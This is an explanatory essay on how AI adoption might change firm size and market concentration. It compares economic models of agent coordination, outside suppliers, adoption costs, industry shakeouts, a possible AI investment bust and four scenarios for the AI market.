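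Today's agents seem to be well below this threshold. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that puts the exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by about 40% to 60%. The estimate excludes the value of finishing sooner. They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other start-ups of the same age, and read it as a sign that firms are getting smaller. But AI copies count as workers in the model, so a start-up with 30 employees and thousands of agents could be large by that measure. Even if data showed smaller firms for many years, a sudden change could still follow, because in this model a small improvement in coordination near the threshold can reorganise a whole industry.

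### If AI makes outside suppliers easier to use

AI agents that share information easily inside a firm might also do so between firms. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that this would favour small specialists in fields where knowledge changes quickly. A firm that combined software from many suppliers used to need a separate link between each pair of suppliers whose software had to work together, which meant up to 45 links for ten suppliers and 4,950 for a hundred. If every supplier connects to one shared standard, a hundred suppliers need only a hundred links.

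Somebody still has to check the results. For a task that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost as

checking cost = b × k^γ + d × q × k²

where b and d are constants. The part with γ covers checks on each supplier's own work, and γ is below 1 if the firm can reuse the same tests. The part with q covers checks that different suppliers' work agrees, and q is the share of suppliers for which this matters. Suppose a task grows from four suppliers to 16 and γ is 0.5. Checking each supplier's work then costs twice as much, but checking that they agree costs 16 times as much. Outside specialists therefore suit research or drafting, where a person can easily review the result. They suit a bank's ledger badly, because every entry has to agree with the others.

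A specialist in legal research can spread the cost of following new laws over hundreds of clients, while a company that does the work itself bears it alone. Klein and Wieczorek think this advantage will outweigh AI's benefits to large firms in law, medicine and software. In logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge changes slowly, they expect AI to make large firms larger. In the fast-changing fields, they also predict a few enormous companies that connect customers to specialists, with medium-sized firms losing ground to both. Most firms could therefore be tiny while concentration rose among the companies that connect them to customers. The owner of a shared standard could also start to favour its own agents, much as Microsoft used its control of Windows against Netscape.

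Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds software for this kind of arrangement, and so far they offer only anecdotes as evidence. But their model makes a testable prediction that adding another supplier should cost a firm about the same whether it already uses ten or a thousand.

Klein and Wieczorek's model differs from the one by Imas and colleagues more in how it treats firms than in how it treats AI. Imas and colleagues do not include the option of buying part of the work from another firm, so they cannot show when that would be cheaper. Klein and Wieczorek let firms either do the work in-house or buy it, and argue that outside suppliers will win in fast-changing fields, but they do not measure the costs of either option. The outcome may depend less on the agents' abilities than on whether companies will trust outsiders with confidential data and on who is liable when an agent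 makes a mistake.

### Fixed costs among firms that use AI

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) study the cost of adopting AI in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In their model, a firm must pay a fixed cost before it can use AI, so only the most productive firms, which are also the largest, adopt it at first. When AI becomes cheaper, those firms use more of it and gain market share, but some smaller firms also begin to use it and take sales from the large ones. The first effect is stronger while few firms use AI, and the second is stronger once many do. The share of sales going to the top tenth of firms therefore rises and then falls, peaking when about 15% of firms use AI.

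Firooz and colleagues took 13 of the model's parameters from earlier research or set them by assumption. They chose the other five so that the model would match facts about the American economy as closely as possible.

| Fact | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs that need AI skills | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Share of firms that use AI | 18% | 15.2% |
| Share of employees who work at those firms | 32% | 33.8% |
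| Pay of skilled workers relative to others | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Growth in AI jobs relative to the fall in AI's price | 0.125 | 0.128 |

Since 18% of American firms already use AI, Firooz and colleagues conclude that concentration should fall as more firms adopt it. But their model puts adoption at 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak, so a small error could put the country on the other side. The definition of adoption matters even more. The 18% figure includes firms that have barely used AI, such as a shop whose owner recently tried a chatbot. If only firms that have reorganised their work around AI count, the United States may still be on the rising part of the curve. But they also cite a survey of executives in four countries in which about 70% said their firms use AI, which would be far beyond the peak.

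They also looked for this pattern in data on listed companies. From 2010 to 2018, the leading firm's share of sales grew by about eight percentage points more in industries where the share of AI jobs rose by one standard deviation more. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was close to zero. This change fits the model, but it could also come from how they measured AI. They counted job advertisements that list AI skills, which are better at identifying firms that build AI than firms that rent it, and renting became much more common in the later period.

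Concentration still rises and then falls when Firooz and colleagues let firms improve the AI with their own data, which could favour large firms. However, if firms adopt AI because it has become cheaper, the average markup, the gap between price and cost, keeps rising in the model even after concentration starts to fall. The model fixes the number of firms that use AI to make other products, so it cannot show whether AI would lead to more start-ups.

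AI suppliers may turn out to face less competition than they do in this model, where new suppliers keep entering until another one could not cover its costs. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition between frontier model developers but warn that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market. Training is a large fixed cost, so a developer with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. A single AI model can also both write code and answer legal questions, so a developer can spread that cost over several markets. If only one or two developers survived and raised their prices, small firms would have less reason to adopt AI, and the fall in concentration that Firooz and colleagues expect might not happen.

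### Entry and shakeout

Many young industries attract a large number of firms and then lose most of them in a shakeout. The American car industry had two decades of heavy entry before its shakeout, and a few firms dominated it by about the Second World War. Beraja and Buera (2025) model this process in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*. In their model, every firm starts small, with high costs, and some discover by chance how to produce cheaply on a large scale. As the number of large firms grows, small firms expect less profit from staying in the industry, so they leave.

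When there are no other small firms left, the value of entering is

(profit while small + λ × value of becoming large) / (r + λ)

where λ is the rate at which small firms become large and r is the interest rate. Suppose λ is 0.02 a year and a small firm loses $1 million a year. If becoming the third large firm is worth $60 million, the chance of doing so is worth 0.02 × 60, or $1.2 million a year, and entry pays. If becoming the fourth is worth only $40 million, the chance is worth $0.8 million a year and nobody enters. The industry ends up with three firms.

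The shakeout can be gradual because each small firm hopes the others will leave first. Entry can also surge just before the shakeout, since a late entrant has less time to wait for the rewards. A wave of new AI start-ups therefore does not guarantee that the market will stay open to newcomers.

The shakeout is sharper when large firms have a much greater cost advantage. Beraja and Buera used data on venture-funded American firms in 155 digital and AI industries to compare firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles of size within each industry. In the typical industry, the larger firm was 40 times the size of the smaller one. In the car industry, the ratio was 33 when the number of firms peaked. By this measure, many AI industries could have a shakeout at least as sharp as the one in cars. But the model assumes that every firm starts small, whereas Google can enter a new AI market with its own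 chips and data centres. The model therefore helps predict how concentrated a market will become, but not whether start-ups or established companies will survive.

### What a bust would do

Firms can also disappear when they lose their funding. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the one in American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After a financial panic in 1893, companies owning about a quarter of the country's track were bankrupt, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems.

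For this to happen in AI, the dominant firms must still have money when their rivals run out. Alphabet could pay for data centres out of its advertising profits, while a start-up that relies on investors might have to sell itself. If a developer's price fell from $50 billion to $5 billion, a dominant firm that couldn't afford it before may be able to buy it.

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. These falls are not yet a bust of the kind Wheeler describes. In the dot-com crash, by comparison, the Nasdaq lost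 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. A lower share price also makes it harder to raise money, but it does not bankrupt a company whose customers keep paying.

That crash only partly supports Wheeler's argument. Thousands of online marketplaces appeared in the late 1990s, and Beraja and Buera note that a sharp shakeout soon followed. But Amazon and Google, which came to dominate online shopping and search, were young companies, and no established giant absorbed them. Telecommunications fits the argument better. WorldCom, which had built a huge data network, went bankrupt in 2002, and the established phone company Verizon bought what remained in 2006.

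AI includes both kinds of business. Data centres resemble railways and telephone networks because they are expensive to build and remain useful after their owner fails. Many AI applications are more like the websites of the 1990s, and a new company can replace a failed one cheaply. Wheeler's prediction is therefore more plausible for computing power than for applications. Even in computing power, a bust could weaken the dominant firms, which have spent heavily on data centres and own large stakes in AI start-ups. It could also leave a lot of unused capacity that newcomers could rent cheaply.

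Beraja and Buera are less worried about acting late. They conclude that if large firms have a big cost advantage, a government can wait until an industry has become too concentrated, provided it commits to intervening then. They make an exception for when large firms can block competitors, because the government must then be ready to support small firms as soon as the first large one appears. If buying up failing rivals has the same effect as blocking them, this exception would support Wheeler's call for early action.

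### Four scenarios and their signs

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures for the AI market into four scenarios by how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one. The table pairs each scenario with a sign that would point to it.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Developers with small budgets match the best models, and customers switch to them |
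| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Rival models sell at similar, falling prices while fewer companies can afford to train them |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Small developers lead in fields such as medicine and charge more than general models do |
| Big AI | No | High | One or two developers stay ahead for years and can raise prices without losing customers |

The best case for small adopters is that AI becomes generic. Cheap AI would help more of them cover the fixed cost in the model by Firooz and colleagues, and Gahntz expects most of the value to go to applications and distribution. Value from distribution could still favour large firms with many existing customers, as Teece's argument about complementary assets suggests.

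In the Brent Crude scenario, named after a standard grade of oil, adopters would also get cheap AI, but only a few very large companies could produce it. Wheeler's bust seems most likely in this scenario. Railways also had high fixed costs and offered similar services, which made price wars hard to survive. A model developer that had committed to buying computing power for many years could be in the same position.

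Specialized Frontiers is closest to the world of small experts that Klein and Wieczorek describe, although a large hospital group or manufacturer might own the data that gives a specialist its advantage. Big AI is the outcome Korinek and Vipra warn about. Gahntz argues that only this scenario would justify the very high valuations of the leading AI developers.

Gahntz also concludes that companies that sell chips and computing power win in all four scenarios. That is plausible if cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it. But if developers learned to train and run good models with far less computing power, and AI use did not grow enough to make up the difference, those suppliers would have built too much capacity. Falling rental prices for chips and idle data centres would be early signs of this.

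These scenarios describe the supply of AI, so they don't establish how large the firms that use it will become. Cheap, interchangeable models could lead to thousands of small specialist firms or to giant firms staffed mostly by agents. Imas and colleagues suggest measuring how much output rises as identical agents are added to a group, with computing power per agent held constant. They would also track firms' spending on AI alongside their payroll, because headcount alone would make a company with few employees and an enormous computing bill look small.
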